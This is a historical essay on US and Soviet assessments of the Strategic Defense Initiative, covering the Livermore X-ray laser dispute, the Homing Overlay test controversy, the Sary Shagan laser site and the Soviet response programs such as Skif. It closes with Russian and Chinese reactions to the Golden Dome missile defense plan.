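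Roy Woodruff, the associate director responsible for the program, considered these statements "overly optimistic and technically incorrect." He drafted a letter to Keyworth saying that many physics questions were still open and that the laser was not ready for engineering. In another, to Nitze, he called a weapon like the desk-sized one "not impossible, but very unlikely." He estimated that, at its current funding, Livermore could not reach even Excalibur's brightness by the end of the century. About $150 million a year for several years might be enough to reach it, but a complete weapon would take more years and several billion dollars.

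Roger Batzel, Livermore's director, preferred that Woodruff not send the letters, and Woodruff didn't send them. Batzel thought Keyworth, a physicist, would know Teller as a "technical optimist," and he objected to Woodruff asking Nitze for money outside the normal budget process. Woodruff made his case in person instead, briefly to Keyworth and for two hours to Nitze, but he left Nitze nothing in writing. He never got to present his views to Casey or to the national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, who had also received a letter from Teller. Woodruff resigned as associate director in October 1985.

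Some of the measurements were also in doubt. Wood had based his CIA briefing on test results that Livermore later found to be incorrect, and the laboratory corrected the briefing that summer. A newspaper report that flawed instruments were producing inaccurate data prompted a separate review, GAO's *SDI Program* (1986). GAO found no "design flaw" in the instruments, but it did find that Livermore scientists had questioned the accuracy of some of the data and that the laboratory had reconfigured some of its equipment.

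The 1988 review was more favorable to Teller and Wood than Woodruff had hoped. GAO found that most of the statements he objected to resembled the laboratory's official statements, including his own. In a January 1984 memorandum, for example, Woodruff had described two of the three disputed measurements as in "excellent quantitative agreement" with predictions, a stronger phrase than Teller's. The Livermore scientists GAO interviewed disagreed about whether the challenged statements were accurate.

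This does not vindicate Teller, because GAO measured his claims against the laboratory's official statements and did not try to determine whether anyone's claims were correct. If the whole laboratory was too optimistic, his claims would not stand out. On the main point the evidence favors Woodruff. His successor told GAO that the laser had not been ready for engineering in 1983 and still was not. Batzel had testified to a House committee in 1986 that no data supported the desk-sized weapon, though he told GAO that none refuted it either.

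The Energy Department also had two former heads of weapons laboratories investigate the affair. They concluded that Teller and Wood had been optimistic but had presented their views as their own. Senior officials who had heard the claims told one of the investigators that they did not feel misled. Critics in Congress were less satisfied, and one called GAO's work "inaccurate, misleading, and biased." GAO refused to retract it, according to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* (1989).

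Optimism about the American X-ray laser also made the Soviet threat look worse. If Livermore was close to building one, Soviet physicists might be too, and GAO noted that a Soviet version could endanger American equipment in space. According to Westwick, the Soviet Union tested an X-ray laser in late 1987.

### The Homing Overlay Experiment

The Army began the Homing Overlay Experiment in 1977, six years before Reagan's speech, to find out whether an interceptor could destroy a warhead by ramming it. According to The Eagle's *The Homing Overlay Experiment* (2007), written by an Army historical office, a target flew from California toward Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific, and the interceptor launched about 20 minutes later. Above the atmosphere, an infrared sensor found the target and a computer refined the course. Just before impact, the interceptor unfurled a 13-foot net of metal spokes. The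 first three attempts failed. On 10 June 1984, the fourth interceptor hit its target at a combined speed of more than four miles per second.

In August 1993 the *New York Times* reported that officials had rigged this fourth test. It cited four unnamed former Reagan administration officials, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress, Soviets Fooled on 'Star Wars,' Paper Says*. They said the test was part of a deception program that also misled Congress and helped persuade Moscow to spend tens of billions of dollars countering SDI. The Christian Science Monitor's *Hasty Judgment on Star Wars Test* describes the allegation that a beacon on the target transmitted to a receiver on the interceptor. The Independent's *Test inquiry* (1993) reports that Secretary of Defense Aspin ordered an investigation and that Weinberger denied the allegation.

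GAO found in July 1994 that the Pentagon had planned to deceive the Soviet Union about American missile defense by making near misses look like hits. The plan was to put explosives on the target that would go off even if the interceptor missed, according to Stars and Stripes' *Star wars tests allegedly rigged to deceive soviets* (1994). The planners also hoped to affect arms control negotiations and Soviet spending on countermeasures.

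The plan apparently never produced a false hit. According to GAO's summary, it covered the first two tests, and the Pentagon dropped it before the third. Stars and Stripes gives a slightly different account, in which the first three interceptors all missed by too much for an explosion to fool anyone.

GAO found that the interceptor in the fourth test destroyed the target by colliding with it, and that the interceptor's own infrared sensor had guided it. The target carried a radar beacon for tracking from the ground, but the interceptor had no receiver for it. The Eagle complains, with some justice, that newspapers gave GAO's conclusion much less attention than the original accusation, but its own account leaves out the deception plan.

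The testers had nevertheless made the target easier to detect by enhancing its infrared visibility. GAO considered this reasonable, given the uncertainty about the sensor, but the Pentagon had not told Congress about it. Senator David Pryor, who had requested the investigation, remained convinced that it was part of a pattern of deception. The enhancement matters more for judging feasibility than the abandoned explosives do, because the Soviet Union would not have made its warheads easier to detect.

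A deception plan can make test results less informative even to people who know about it. Suppose an interceptor hits 60 percent of the time if the technology is sound and 40 percent if it is not, which gives the factor of 1.5 in the earlier updating example. If the testers can disguise half the misses as hits, observers see apparent hits 80 percent of the time if the technology is sound and 70 percent if it is not, and the factor falls to about 1.14. After one apparent hit, a skeptic who starts at 5 percent should move only to about 5.7 percent if they know about the deception, but would move to about 7 percent if they don't.

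Little evidence supports the claim that the plan fooled Moscow. The claim came from the unnamed officials of 1993, and GAO's findings cover only the test and what the Pentagon told Congress. The Soviet evidence also fits the claim poorly. Podvig found that most of the projects in the large Soviet program of July 1985 had existed before then. The antisatellite missile that Moscow approved in 1984 was clearly a response to American tests, since the decision came two weeks after the second flight of a similar American missile, but that American missile was not part of SDI. If the June 1984 interception impressed Soviet officials, they were reacting to a real collision.

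### Soviet lasers and the visit to Sary Shagan

Americans were alarmed about Soviet beam weapons before SDI began. *Article on Soviet Beam Weapons*, a press report in the CIA's files, described an Air Force-sponsored team that believed the Soviets had succeeded in all seven areas of physics needed for a particle-beam weapon. But Soviet officials rejected every such weapon their designers proposed during the 1970s.

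In the 1980s American attention centered on Sary Shagan, the range in Kazakhstan where the Terra-3 laser project had failed. According to Velikhov's *Reference note* of 7 February 1987, American officials claimed that a laser there could destroy satellites and would be able to destroy warheads by 1990. Soviet spokesmen replied that the laser only tracked satellites and was thousands of times too weak to destroy one. Velikhov proposed that Gorbachev invite five to eight American scientists and journalists to see for themselves. He thought the American claims had done real damage, and reported that the British foreign secretary had said they finally persuaded him to support British participation in SDI.

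Velikhov's colleagues were divided over the visit. The Foreign Ministry and Chervov, of the General Staff, supported it. Akhromeyev was half in favor, but worried that the Pentagon would point to the size of the buildings as proof that the Soviet Union meant to create such weapons later. The commander of the air defense forces opposed it because the Americans might guess future plans.

Other officials, apparently in the party's defense industry department, objected in an undated *Reference Note on the proposal of comrade Y. P. Velikhov*. They wrote that one laser produced only about 5 kilowatts and another looked like "a museum item," and that showing these to foreigners would make the country seem either extremely backward or insincere. Their main objection was strategic. American exaggeration made Soviet technology look more formidable than it was, and they could not see "why we have to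 prove our lack of means" for undermining SDI.

The same officials regarded the American claims as a deliberate provocation, not an honest mistake, because they assumed that American satellites could easily identify what was at the site. They also privately conceded that one installation, Terra-3K, was recognizably a test model for aiming weapons. The Soviet public statement that the complex was only for tracking was therefore misleading, although the statement about its power was correct.

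The visit finally took place in July 1989, arranged by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences. *Sary Shagan and Kyshtym* (Cochran, Paine and von Hippel, 1989) describes the two laser systems the Americans saw. One combined 19 ruby lasers of 5 watts each. The other was a carbon dioxide laser with an output of 20 kilowatts, of which only 1 or 2 kilowatts got through the optics. The mirrors had no cooling, and the computers used 1960s technology and punch cards. The operators had tracked aircraft fitted with special reflectors at up to 70 kilometers but had never managed to track a satellite continuously.

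The laser spot-size formula applied earlier to orbiting weapons gives an idea of how weak this was. A 2-kilowatt beam from the carbon dioxide laser, 30 centimeters wide at the start, would spread to about 21 meters across at 500 kilometers. Each square centimeter of a satellite would receive roughly half a milliwatt, less than a hundredth of the power it gets from sunlight. Even the full 20 kilowatts would deliver much less than sunlight. A satellite's telescope pointed straight at the laser might still be vulnerable, because it would concentrate the light on its sensor.

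A Pentagon spokesman said that the visitors' videotape "just confirms what we have been saying for four years now" and that the lasers could significantly damage a satellite, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet 'Star Wars' Laser Facility Still Poses Threat, Pentagon Says* (1989). The visitors maintained that the laser would need to be 1,000 times more powerful to do so. Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, argued that the visitors had seen a "snapshot" of one part of a much larger effort.

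Gaffney had a point about the larger effort. The Soviet officials who opposed the visit had mentioned an antisatellite project, Gamma, for which they planned an experimental module at the range by 1991. But the Pentagon's claim was about specific lasers, and it would be wrong even if better ones existed elsewhere.

The buildings help explain how the Americans could have misjudged the site. Near the lasers, the visitors found an empty underground room about 70 meters long, with blast doors and a heavy blast wall on the ground above. Their hosts said the Soviet Union had built it around 1970 for a high-powered laser driven by chemical explosions and had abandoned the project early. From orbit, the structures would have looked much the same whether or not they held a weapon. An article in Physics Today (1989) mentions the "empty structures" at Sary Shagan that American officials often asked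 about.

### Forecasting the Soviet response

American intelligence analysts had to predict how Moscow would respond to a system that nobody had yet designed. In the RAND study *The Soviet Union and the Strategic Defense Initiative*, Lambeth (1986) pointed out that forecasters were uncertain about both Soviet intentions and what the United States would eventually do with SDI.

Allen Thomson helped draft a joint forecast that US intelligence agencies produced in September 1983, and he described the process in a newsgroup post, *Re: NMD test fails!* (2000). Thomson was a technical analyst with no expertise in economics, so he put in a few placeholder sentences saying that new weapons would place "substantial additional pressures" on the Soviet economy. He then asked the economic analysts for something better, but none would provide it, and his placeholders became the agreed judgment of the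 intelligence community. The forecast also discussed what the Soviets would be able to do "from 2005 onward," but the Soviet Union dissolved 13 years before then. Thomson recalled that anyone who suggested even a tiny chance of collapse would have been "branded a kook."

By November 1987 the CIA had done much more work on the economics. It estimated the cost of several possible responses but stressed that it was not predicting these particular forces or judging whether they would work.

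| Possible response | What it would include | Cost (billion 1982 rubles) |
|---|---|---|
| Overwhelm the defense | Larger production of three types of intercontinental missile over 10 years | 73 |
| Go around it | Up to 320 bombers, with tankers and 7,700 cruise missiles | 33 |
| Attack the satellites with interceptors | From a few hundred to 1,200 interceptors | Under 10 to about 25 |
| Attack the satellites with space mines | About 60 satellites that destroy others nearby | 6 |
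| Build a similar defense on the ground | 3,200 nuclear-armed interceptors | 50 |

The first two totals include money the CIA expected Moscow to spend on those weapons anyway. The CIA's figures support the Soviet claim that attacking the satellites would be the cheapest response, but the advantage is modest. The space mines cost 12 percent as much as the ground-based defense, compared with about 5 percent for the antisatellite package in the Soviet internal estimate. The two packages differ, so the comparison is rough. The CIA concluded that Soviet public claims of a quick and cheap response probably understated the sacrifices that anything more than a limited response would require.

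The 1987 study was right about three things. It found no sign of major new weapons purchases in response to SDI, and reported that Soviet studies had recommended countering the system rather than copying it. It also predicted that Soviet beam research would continue whatever happened to SDI, because that research had begun before SDI. Podvig's documents are consistent with all three.

The CIA's assessment was weaker on timing and motive. The agency expected Moscow to make its key decisions in 1988–90, when it prepared the next five-year plan, but the leadership had already approved its large research program in July 1985. The CIA thought that changes in Soviet research probably reflected a desire to keep the United States from gaining a technological advantage. Podvig gives much more weight to design bureaus seeking support for their existing projects. An analyst could infer a strategic motive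 from rising budgets, but lobbying inside Soviet ministries was much harder to see from Washington. The longer-range forecasts could not be fairly tested because the Soviet Union dissolved in the first year of the new five-year plan.

### Who gained, and who corrected the claims

Both sides had reasons to exaggerate. A promising X-ray laser helped Livermore seek funding, and even Woodruff's unsent correction included a budget. In 1989 the Pentagon cited Soviet antisatellite capabilities while seeking $94.5 million for similar American weapons. SDI officials also had an interest in good test results. According to Aviation Week (1992), GAO accused them that year of publicly exaggerating the results of four of seven key flight experiments, and they disputed most of the accusations.

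Some intelligence officers wanted more publicity about Soviet programs. Gershwin, the senior intelligence officer for strategic weapons, complained to the director of the CIA in October 1986 that the administration's efforts appeared "puny." He thought most of the published material was accurate, and much of it was, including the claims that the Soviet Union had a missile defense around Moscow and a working antisatellite weapon. But he warned that another public presentation might lead to accusations that intelligence officers were politicizing their work by releasing it selectively, and that the Pentagon lacked the credibility to make the case itself.

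Westwick quotes Sagdeev as saying, "If Americans oversold SDI, we Russians overbought it." The Soviet defense industry benefited when American weapons looked threatening, and officials embarrassed by old equipment had reason to keep foreigners out.

The American checks worked slowly and unevenly. Livermore corrected Wood's energy figures within months because its own scientists had the data. The Homing Overlay deception plan stayed hidden from Congress for about ten years, until a newspaper published a partly false accusation and GAO investigated it. After the X-ray laser dispute, Livermore planned a written policy to separate its official positions from its scientists' personal opinions.

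The Soviet Union had no public auditor like GAO, and Velikhov had to argue his case in secret with the officials who controlled the site. More than two years passed between his proposal and the American visit. In December 1989, ten Soviet scientists and arms negotiators toured a California laser laboratory that did SDI work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Visit TRW Lab for Precedent-Setting Briefing on SDI Work* (1989). American officials hoped to make such visits routine.

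## How the assessments turned into Soviet weapons programs

SDI alarmed Soviet political leaders, but the defense industry saw it as an opportunity. Podvig, who interviewed two former chief designers in 2002, describes the industry as "quite enthusiastic" about the American program because it helped designers argue for their own projects.

The two ministries with the most to gain were the Ministry of General Machine Building, which produced missiles, space launchers and spacecraft, and the Ministry of Radio Industry, which produced radars and had traditionally been in charge of missile defense. Each oversaw several design bureaus, the organizations that developed Soviet weapons.

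### Why skeptical reports did not stop the projects

The Velikhov commission doubted that beam weapons would be ready before about 2000, which could have been a reason to spend nothing, but the internal reports also recommended more research. A ministry could therefore accept all their doubts and still ask for a laboratory. The CIA heard that Soviet studies of SDI also listed technologies in which Soviet research was inadequate and recommended more work on them.

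These recommendations explain the research on lasers better than they explain the rest of what the industry obtained. A report that beam weapons were 15 years away gave little reason to build new short-range rockets to protect missile silos. The government approved such projects partly because of how it made decisions. Some officials feared that missile defenses would upset the nuclear balance, but according to Podvig, the defense industry's procedures did not normally take such concerns into account. These officials also had no plan of their own, while the industry had combined its proposals into one large package by the summer of 1985.

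The Reagan administration was considering whether to stop observing SALT II, an unratified 1979 treaty that limited long-range missiles and bombers, and Moscow already had the impression that arms control was breaking down. Podvig thinks this contributed, along with SDI, to the approval of the industry's package.

### The decision of 15 July 1985

On 15 July 1985 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the Council of Ministers (the Soviet cabinet) approved research and development toward "a multi-layered defense system with ground-based and space-based elements." They wanted the technology ready by 1995 in case the country needed such a system, but did not commit to deploying one.

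This distinction helps reconcile two accounts of Gorbachev's role. The journalist David Hoffman discovered the Kataev papers and used them in his book *The Dead Hand*. According to *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*, a web page about the book, designers presented Gorbachev with a "colossal plan" for a Soviet Star Wars within months of his taking office, but he "would not do it." The leadership did approve the research four months after he took office, but it never approved building the system.

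The Ministry of Radio Industry ran the first of two programs, D-20, which covered ground-based defenses. Its core was the A-135, a new version of the missile defense around Moscow that the ABM Treaty allowed. The government had approved the A-135 in 1978, together with a successor, the A-235, which was meant to protect major administrative centers and military sites. The July decision called for the A-135 to be ready for tests in 1987 and for designs of the A-235 and a further successor, the A-1035, to be complete by 1988.

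D-20 also included close-range defenses for missile silos and other military sites. One of these, the movable S-550, continued an effort dating from the early 1960s. Planners hoped to test it in 1990 and have it ready for deployment in 1992. Another system, Sambo, would apparently have used metal rods to destroy warheads just above a silo. Aiming is easier at such short range, but the silo must withstand a nearby nuclear explosion. About a year later Mozyr, which used small interceptors with conventional explosives, absorbed or replaced Sambo. Much of the rest of D-20 was research on computers, interceptors and ways to tell warheads from decoys.

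The Ministry of General Machine Building ran the other program, SK-1000, which resembled SDI more closely. It included research on beam weapons for use against missiles in flight and studies of space-strike weapons for attacking the ground. In his letter to Reagan a month earlier, Gorbachev had accused the United States of developing the kind of weapon that the Soviet leadership was now paying to study.

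The most advanced part of SK-1000 was a group of antisatellite weapons. Two of them, Skif and Kaskad, had been in development since the 1970s. Skif would carry a laser into orbit, and Kaskad would carry interceptor missiles. Two others were new. Kamin was a space mine that its designers did not expect to fly before 1992. Naryad-V would use SS-19 missiles to launch interceptors at satellites up to 35,000 kilometers high, and its designers hoped to test it in 1987.

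In December 1985, two Soviet military writers publicly listed space mines among the possible responses to SDI, the Los Angeles Times reported. Two days later, Velikhov denied that the Soviet Union was pursuing anything like Star Wars.

SK-1000 also contained nearly every Soviet launcher and satellite program, including the heavy Energia rocket, the Buran space shuttle, the Mir space station and navigation satellites. Most of these clearly predated the decision. Podvig suspects that the industry bundled them with the anti-SDI projects to get more reliable access to resources.

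### Skif, from 1976 to 1987

The Energia design bureau began studying Skif and Kaskad in 1976. It first hoped to shoot down American missiles early in their flight, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Soviet Star Wars*, but the Defense Ministry decided that Soviet technology was not good enough. Before Reagan had proposed a space-based defense, the ministry told the designers to target American missile defense satellites instead, although the United States had none and had not approved any.

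By 1984 the designers had built no hardware, because they had no laser suitable for a spacecraft. That August the Ministry of General Machine Building ordered a demonstration craft, Skif-D. It would carry a carbon dioxide laser of about one megawatt that engineers had already tested on a transport plane. The government approved the new plan in December.

This laser was far too weak for missile defense. Carter's hypothetical laser had 20 times the power and about a quarter of the wavelength. With a mirror of the same size, it would put about 300 times as much power on each square centimeter of a distant target. Satellites are much easier to damage than missiles. According to Smithsonian magazine, the Soviet laser could have destroyed one in low orbit, but Podvig writes that this type of laser was unsuitable for antisatellite missions.

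Smithsonian magazine and Podvig also disagree about why the project revived. Smithsonian calls SDI an "instant kick in the pants" for Soviet space weapons and credits it with releasing money for flight hardware. Podvig found no direct evidence that SDI led to the 1984 decision. He thinks the most likely reason was that the Energia rocket would soon be ready to fly, though the American program probably made lobbying easier. Podvig's explanation fits the evidence better, because the order for Skif-D came 17 months after Reagan's speech and the spacecraft was too heavy for the existing Proton rocket.

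SDI's influence is easier to see in July 1985, when the leadership ordered a launch as early as 1986. Buran's delay was another reason to hurry. It left the first Energia rocket without a payload, and Skif's designers offered a simplified craft called Skif-DM.

Skif-DM had no weapon on board. It carried a radar, a low-power laser for aiming, and balloon targets that it would release and track. It also had equipment for venting gas without pushing the spacecraft off course, which a large gas laser would need because it produces a lot of hot exhaust. The engineers planned to release xenon and krypton rather than carbon dioxide, so that American analysts would mistake the flight for a geophysics experiment.

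More than 70 firms worked on Skif, and managers accepted almost no excuses for missing a deadline. To save time and money, engineers reused parts from other spacecraft. The section with the engines and controls came from a design for the smaller Proton rocket and could not withstand the vibration near Energia's engines. The engineers moved it to the top, so Skif-DM rode into space backward and had to turn around before firing its engines.

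By early 1987 Gorbachev was trying to negotiate limits on space weapons, and the leadership canceled the tracking and gas-venting experiments. The Politburo, the party's highest decision-making body, approved the launch only at the last moment. On 15 May 1987 the Energia rocket performed well. Skif-DM, which weighed between 80 and 95 tons depending on the account, separated from the rocket, tumbled through two full revolutions, fired its engines in the wrong direction, and fell into the Pacific. Podvig and Smithsonian magazine blame a software error, while Westwick blames a faulty sensor. By September all work on the next spacecraft had stopped, though nobody formally ended the program.

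In late 1986 the Soviet Union had a larger spacecraft, Skif, nearly ready to launch, but it still lacked the laser that would have made Skif a weapon. Smithsonian magazine's argument that the Soviet Union was then closer than the United States to fielding a weapon in space is therefore doubtful, although the Soviets were closer to launching a vehicle for one.

### From copying to countering

Other parts of the July 1985 package faltered at about the same time. Podvig found no evidence that SK-1000's beam weapon projects continued after 1987. The A-135 survived, partly because it complied with the ABM Treaty, but work on it slowed. Soviet officers had drawn up requirements for missile defenses that the available technology could not meet. The coming treaty on intermediate-range missiles would also remove one of the A-135's main targets, the American Pershing II. Its designers expected the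 system to intercept up to 35 of these missiles. The A-135 entered trial service in December 1989, and crews finished installing its interceptors in 1992.

The leadership put more effort into countermeasures instead. On 14 October 1986, two days after the Reykjavik summit ended without an agreement, the Politburo asked for proposals to speed up work against an American defense, especially its satellites. In response, the leadership approved two programs in the summer of 1987. Protivodeystviye ("counteraction") was mainly for getting Soviet missiles through a defense, and Kontseptsiya-R ("Concept R") was for destroying the defense's satellites.

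Much of Protivodeystviye was again older than its name. It appears to have grown out of SP-2000, a broad plan to modernize Soviet missiles, submarines and bombers. SP-2000's missile projects had until 1988 or 1989 to produce draft designs and had no dates for flight tests, so it was not a crash program. It also included unlikely ideas such as Podzol, which would have put long-range cruise missiles on helicopters.

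To get through the boost phase, Soviet engineers studied faster-burning engines, heat-absorbing coatings and rotating missiles, much as American critics of SDI had predicted. For the midcourse phase, they studied decoys and maneuvering and gliding warheads. The CIA reported in November 1987 that it had no evidence of a fast-burn missile intended to counter SDI. It also noted that Soviet missiles' burn times were getting shorter anyway as rocket technology improved, so a faster-burning missile would not by itself have been evidence of a response.

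The most inventive proposal was the "modular missile," which would have several second stages side by side on a single first stage. The SS-18 would carry eight of them and the smaller SS-24 between five and ten. After the first stage burned out, 100 modified SS-18s would become 800 separate boosters, and the defense would have to destroy each one before it released its warheads. A poster in the Kataev papers compares the missile's flight with the lowest altitudes at which American interceptors, X-ray lasers and chemical lasers could hit it. The designers estimated that the change would reduce the payload only slightly and make the missile much more likely to get through, but they had an interest in a favorable estimate, and nobody ever tested the idea.

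Protivodeystviye also included ways to protect missiles on the ground. Designers considered moving SS-24s among many shelters and building silos 0.5 to 1 kilometer apart instead of the usual 6 to 10. Both ideas closely resembled American proposals for the MX. They would have helped more missiles survive a first strike, but would not have helped them penetrate a shield.

Kontseptsiya-R brought together the Radio Industry ministry's antisatellite weapons. Kontakt was a rocket that a MiG-31 fighter would launch at satellites up to 600 kilometers high. IS-MU was an upgrade of a ground-launched interceptor already in service. Amulet, a nonnuclear interceptor that would allow the Moscow missile defense to attack satellites, appears to have been the only new weapon. Kontseptsiya-R was the cheap antisatellite package in the internal Soviet cost estimate.

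The rival ministries now had similar weapons. Naryad-V and IS-MU both launched interceptors from the ground, but the Ministry of General Machine Building had complete control of Naryad-V, while IS-MU belonged to the Ministry of Radio Industry. Having both made some military sense, since Naryad-V could reach much higher orbits and fit in existing missile silos. Still, the overlap is what one would expect if each ministry wanted its own weapon.

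The Soviet Union carried out none of Protivodeystviye's countermeasures or basing plans. They were mostly meant for use if arms talks failed or the United States left the ABM Treaty, and they would have had to wait for the missiles due in the mid-1990s.

### Which projects SDI caused

D-20 and SK-1000 included work that was already under way before SDI, so describing them as the Soviet answer to SDI overstates its influence. A project probably started because of SDI if it began after March 1983 and its main purpose was to defeat an American space defense. SDI accelerated an older project if officials brought forward its deadlines or increased its funding in response. If an older project continued much as before under a new heading, officials had only relabeled it.

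| Project | Began | Probable role of SDI | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-135 Moscow defense | Approved in 1978 | Relabeled | Trial service in 1989 |
| Energia rocket and Buran shuttle | 1970s | Relabeled | Both flew; Buran flew once |
| Skif | 1976 | Accelerated in 1985 | Failed launch of a mockup in 1987 |
| Kaskad | 1976 | Relabeled, perhaps accelerated | No flight tests by 1990 |
| IS-MU | 1984 or earlier | Relabeled | In service from 1991 to 1993 |
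| Kontakt | 1984 | None; it answered a different American weapon | Interceptor never flew |
| Kamin | 1985 | Probably the reason it started | No flight tests by 1990 |
| Naryad-V | 1985 | Probably the reason it started | One known interceptor test, in 1990 |
| Modular missile | Late 1980s | Probably the reason it started | Stayed on paper |
| Albatros glide vehicle | 1987, perhaps earlier | Helped it win approval | Test flights from 1990 |

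The classification is least certain for the new projects. Albatros, for example, was a planned intercontinental missile carrying a vehicle that would glide through the atmosphere to avoid detection and interception. Its design bureau, NPO Mashinostroyeniya, presented it as a way to defeat SDI. But Podvig points out that this was the only Soviet missile bureau with no intercontinental missile in development, and that Albatros was its way to get one. SDI may have determined the kind of missile the bureau proposed, but the bureau might have proposed one anyway.

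Officials approved the most ambitious projects in 1985, when their own experts already doubted that SDI would work, and dropped most of them by 1987. This timing also suggests that belief in SDI's feasibility did not drive the response. Podvig found that SDI gave Soviet designers a reason to propose better ballistic missiles. It did not discourage Moscow from investing in them, as some of SDI's supporters had hoped it would.

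### What the response cost

Podvig concludes that the Soviet response to SDI probably put no measurable stress on the economy, contrary to the popular claim that SDI bankrupted the Soviet Union by forcing it into a race it could not afford. The most expensive projects, such as Energia-Buran and the Moscow defense, had begun long before SDI and needed no additional commitment when they became part of the new programs. Most of the other projects never got beyond paper research, and those that did were among the cheapest.

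The first evidence against this conclusion is the CIA's reports of large increases in Soviet research funding. "Space defense" money rose fivefold in 1984 while the overall science budget stayed the same, which suggests that other research lost funding. Some institutes reorganized to do more military work on lasers and spacecraft. In December 1985 Gorbachev also sought help from ten Communist countries, so part of the cost may have fallen outside the Soviet budget.

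Rubles are also an incomplete measure. The CIA thought advanced defenses and countermeasures would compete for the microelectronics and flexible manufacturing systems that Gorbachev needed to modernize civilian industry. Even a small program could do some harm if it took the best engineers. But the CIA was mostly warning about a larger response that Moscow never made, and it noted that research generally uses far fewer resources than production.

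Podvig's argument from age has a weakness, which is that SDI could have raised the cost of a project that began before it by protecting that project from cancellation. Podvig thinks the industry bundled old projects into SK-1000 to secure their funding. If Buran or Skif would otherwise have lost funding in 1985, some of their later cost was due to SDI. His account does not show that anyone was about to cut them, but it does not rule this out.

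The data cannot settle the matter. Podvig considers estimates of Soviet military costs very unreliable and mostly judges the scale of the programs by flight tests and deployed hardware, which would miss money spent in laboratories. Still, an economic burden large enough to help bring down the Soviet Union should have left more hardware than one failed spacecraft and a few antisatellite weapons.

The Soviet Union did not build its own version of SDI, and so avoided the cost of a full-scale response. The ground-based defense in the CIA's 1987 estimates would have cost more than the Soviet Union had spent on procuring all its strategic defenses, including air defenses, in the previous ten years. A space-based system would also have required 40 to 75 percent more spending on heavy rockets.

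The Soviet Union also spent money responding to the American space shuttle. Soviet officials could not see why the United States would build such an uneconomical vehicle unless it had a hidden military purpose, so they built Buran. Buran was a larger and more expensive response than most of the anti-SDI projects, and it began years before Reagan took office.

### What survived the Soviet Union

By 1990 only three of the anti-SDI projects, Albatros, Naryad-V and IS-MU, had reached flight tests. The Foreign Ministry tried several times in 1989 and 1990 to end IS-MU, hoping to strengthen its position in arms talks, but the industry successfully defended it. The upgraded system entered service in April 1991, eight months before the Soviet Union dissolved, and Russia retired it in August 1993.

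Designers had discussed deploying as many as 100 Naryad-V interceptors, but the only known test of one was a suborbital flight in November 1990. Russia later used the upper stage developed for the project as a space booster, the Briz-K. Podvig thought in 2017 that Russia had preserved the antisatellite part and could probably revive it.

Albatros split into two projects. The government canceled the original missile in September 1989 but kept the glide vehicle, which flew twice in 1990 and again in 1991 and 1992. Russia tested it in February 2004, this time in response to President George W. Bush's missile defenses. Its descendant, Avangard, was one of the weapons President Vladimir Putin unveiled in March 2018.

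A single-warhead design called Universal replaced the Albatros missile. The government assigned the silo version to the Yuzhnoye bureau in Ukraine and the mobile version to a Moscow institute. Yuzhnoye had a prototype ready for flight by 1991 but never launched it. After the Soviet Union broke up, the Moscow institute took over the whole project and completed it as the Topol-M. Russia put the first two in silos in 1997 and accepted the first mobile regiment in 2006.

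Topol-M is therefore only distantly descended from the Soviet response to SDI. It has the single warhead that some American analysts had hoped SDI would encourage, but the Soviet Union already had a mobile single-warhead missile, the Topol, and improving it would have been a natural next step even without SDI.

### Russia, China and Golden Dome

Golden Dome has revived the argument on a larger scale. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that it could cost up to $1.2 trillion over two decades, according to Kurdistan24's *Putin Vows New Missiles Capable of Penetrating All Global Defense Systems*. Russian and Chinese officials have condemned it, and both countries have new weapons that could help defeat it, though most of them predate the plan.

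Russian objections to Golden Dome closely follow Soviet objections to SDI. Fox News reported that Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, called Golden Dome "highly provocative" and said it contradicted the link between offensive and defensive arms. In August 2026 Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy in Geneva, said the system included offensive capabilities, according to RIA Novosti's *Гатилов усомнился в оборонительном характере "Золотого купола"* (2026). Two months later Konstantin Vorontsov, a Foreign Ministry official, told the UN General Assembly that the United States would soon put weapons in space under the plan, and Vesti.ru's *МИД* quotes him as warning of force "in space, from space or against space." Soviet officials had made much the same charge about space-strike weapons.

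Russia's best-known answers to American missile defense are Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone. Neither follows the ballistic path that such defenses are designed to block. Putin presented both in his 2018 speech, seven years before Golden Dome, along with Avangard and the heavy Sarmat missile. University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Russian Federation* traces them to Russian concern that American missile defenses would prevent retaliation. An expert quoted in The Nightly's *Vladimir Putin says Russia now has nuclear-powered missile* dates the underlying effort to the early 2000s, after the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty.

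Putin has given the same history. In May 2026 he said that Burevestnik and Poseidon were in the final stages of development, and OPB's *Putin hails Russia's test launch of a new ballistic missile* (2026) reports that he has described them as part of Russia's response to the 2001 withdrawal. CSIS's *Russia's Nuclear-Powered Burevestnik Missile* notes that Russia has often justified new nuclear weapons by pointing to American missile defenses. Golden Dome is the latest justification. It cannot have started these projects, but it may speed up production or help protect budgets, as SDI did for Skif.

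Oreshnik, a newer Russian missile, is also weak evidence of a response. Russia has used it against Ukraine. With a range of up to 5,000 kilometers, it can reach any target in Europe, so it is not an obvious choice for penetrating a shield over the United States.

China's nuclear buildup also began before Golden Dome. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 600 warheads and is producing more. Zhang (2026) writes in *China's Nuclear Buildup* that the arsenal has more than doubled since 2019. He argues from Chinese sources that its size has followed the leaders' judgment of who their main adversary is. On this view, the arsenal is growing mainly in response to rivalry with the United States, and missile defense is at most one part of that rivalry.

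Golden Dome could still affect how far China's buildup goes. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. To get there from 600 in mid-2026, China would have to add roughly 100 a year, about twice its average pace since 2019. Even that increase would be hard to attribute to Golden Dome, because China could be arming missiles and filling silos that it planned before Golden Dome.

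In late October 2026, China launched a missile from Earth and tried to hit it with a projectile fired from a satellite, according to The Straits Times' *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say* (2026). It is unclear whether the attempt succeeded. This was the first publicly known test of its kind, and it used the same basic approach as Golden Dome's planned orbital interceptors. Novelly (2026) connects the test to Golden Dome in *China space weapons test puts spotlight on Trump's Golden Dome*.

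The test looks more like a symmetric response than anything Russia has shown, but its timing does not show that China was responding to the American system. Trump ordered that system in January 2025, less than two years before the test, and a satellite that can fire at a missile probably takes longer than that to develop. China may have started earlier for its own reasons and then sped up.

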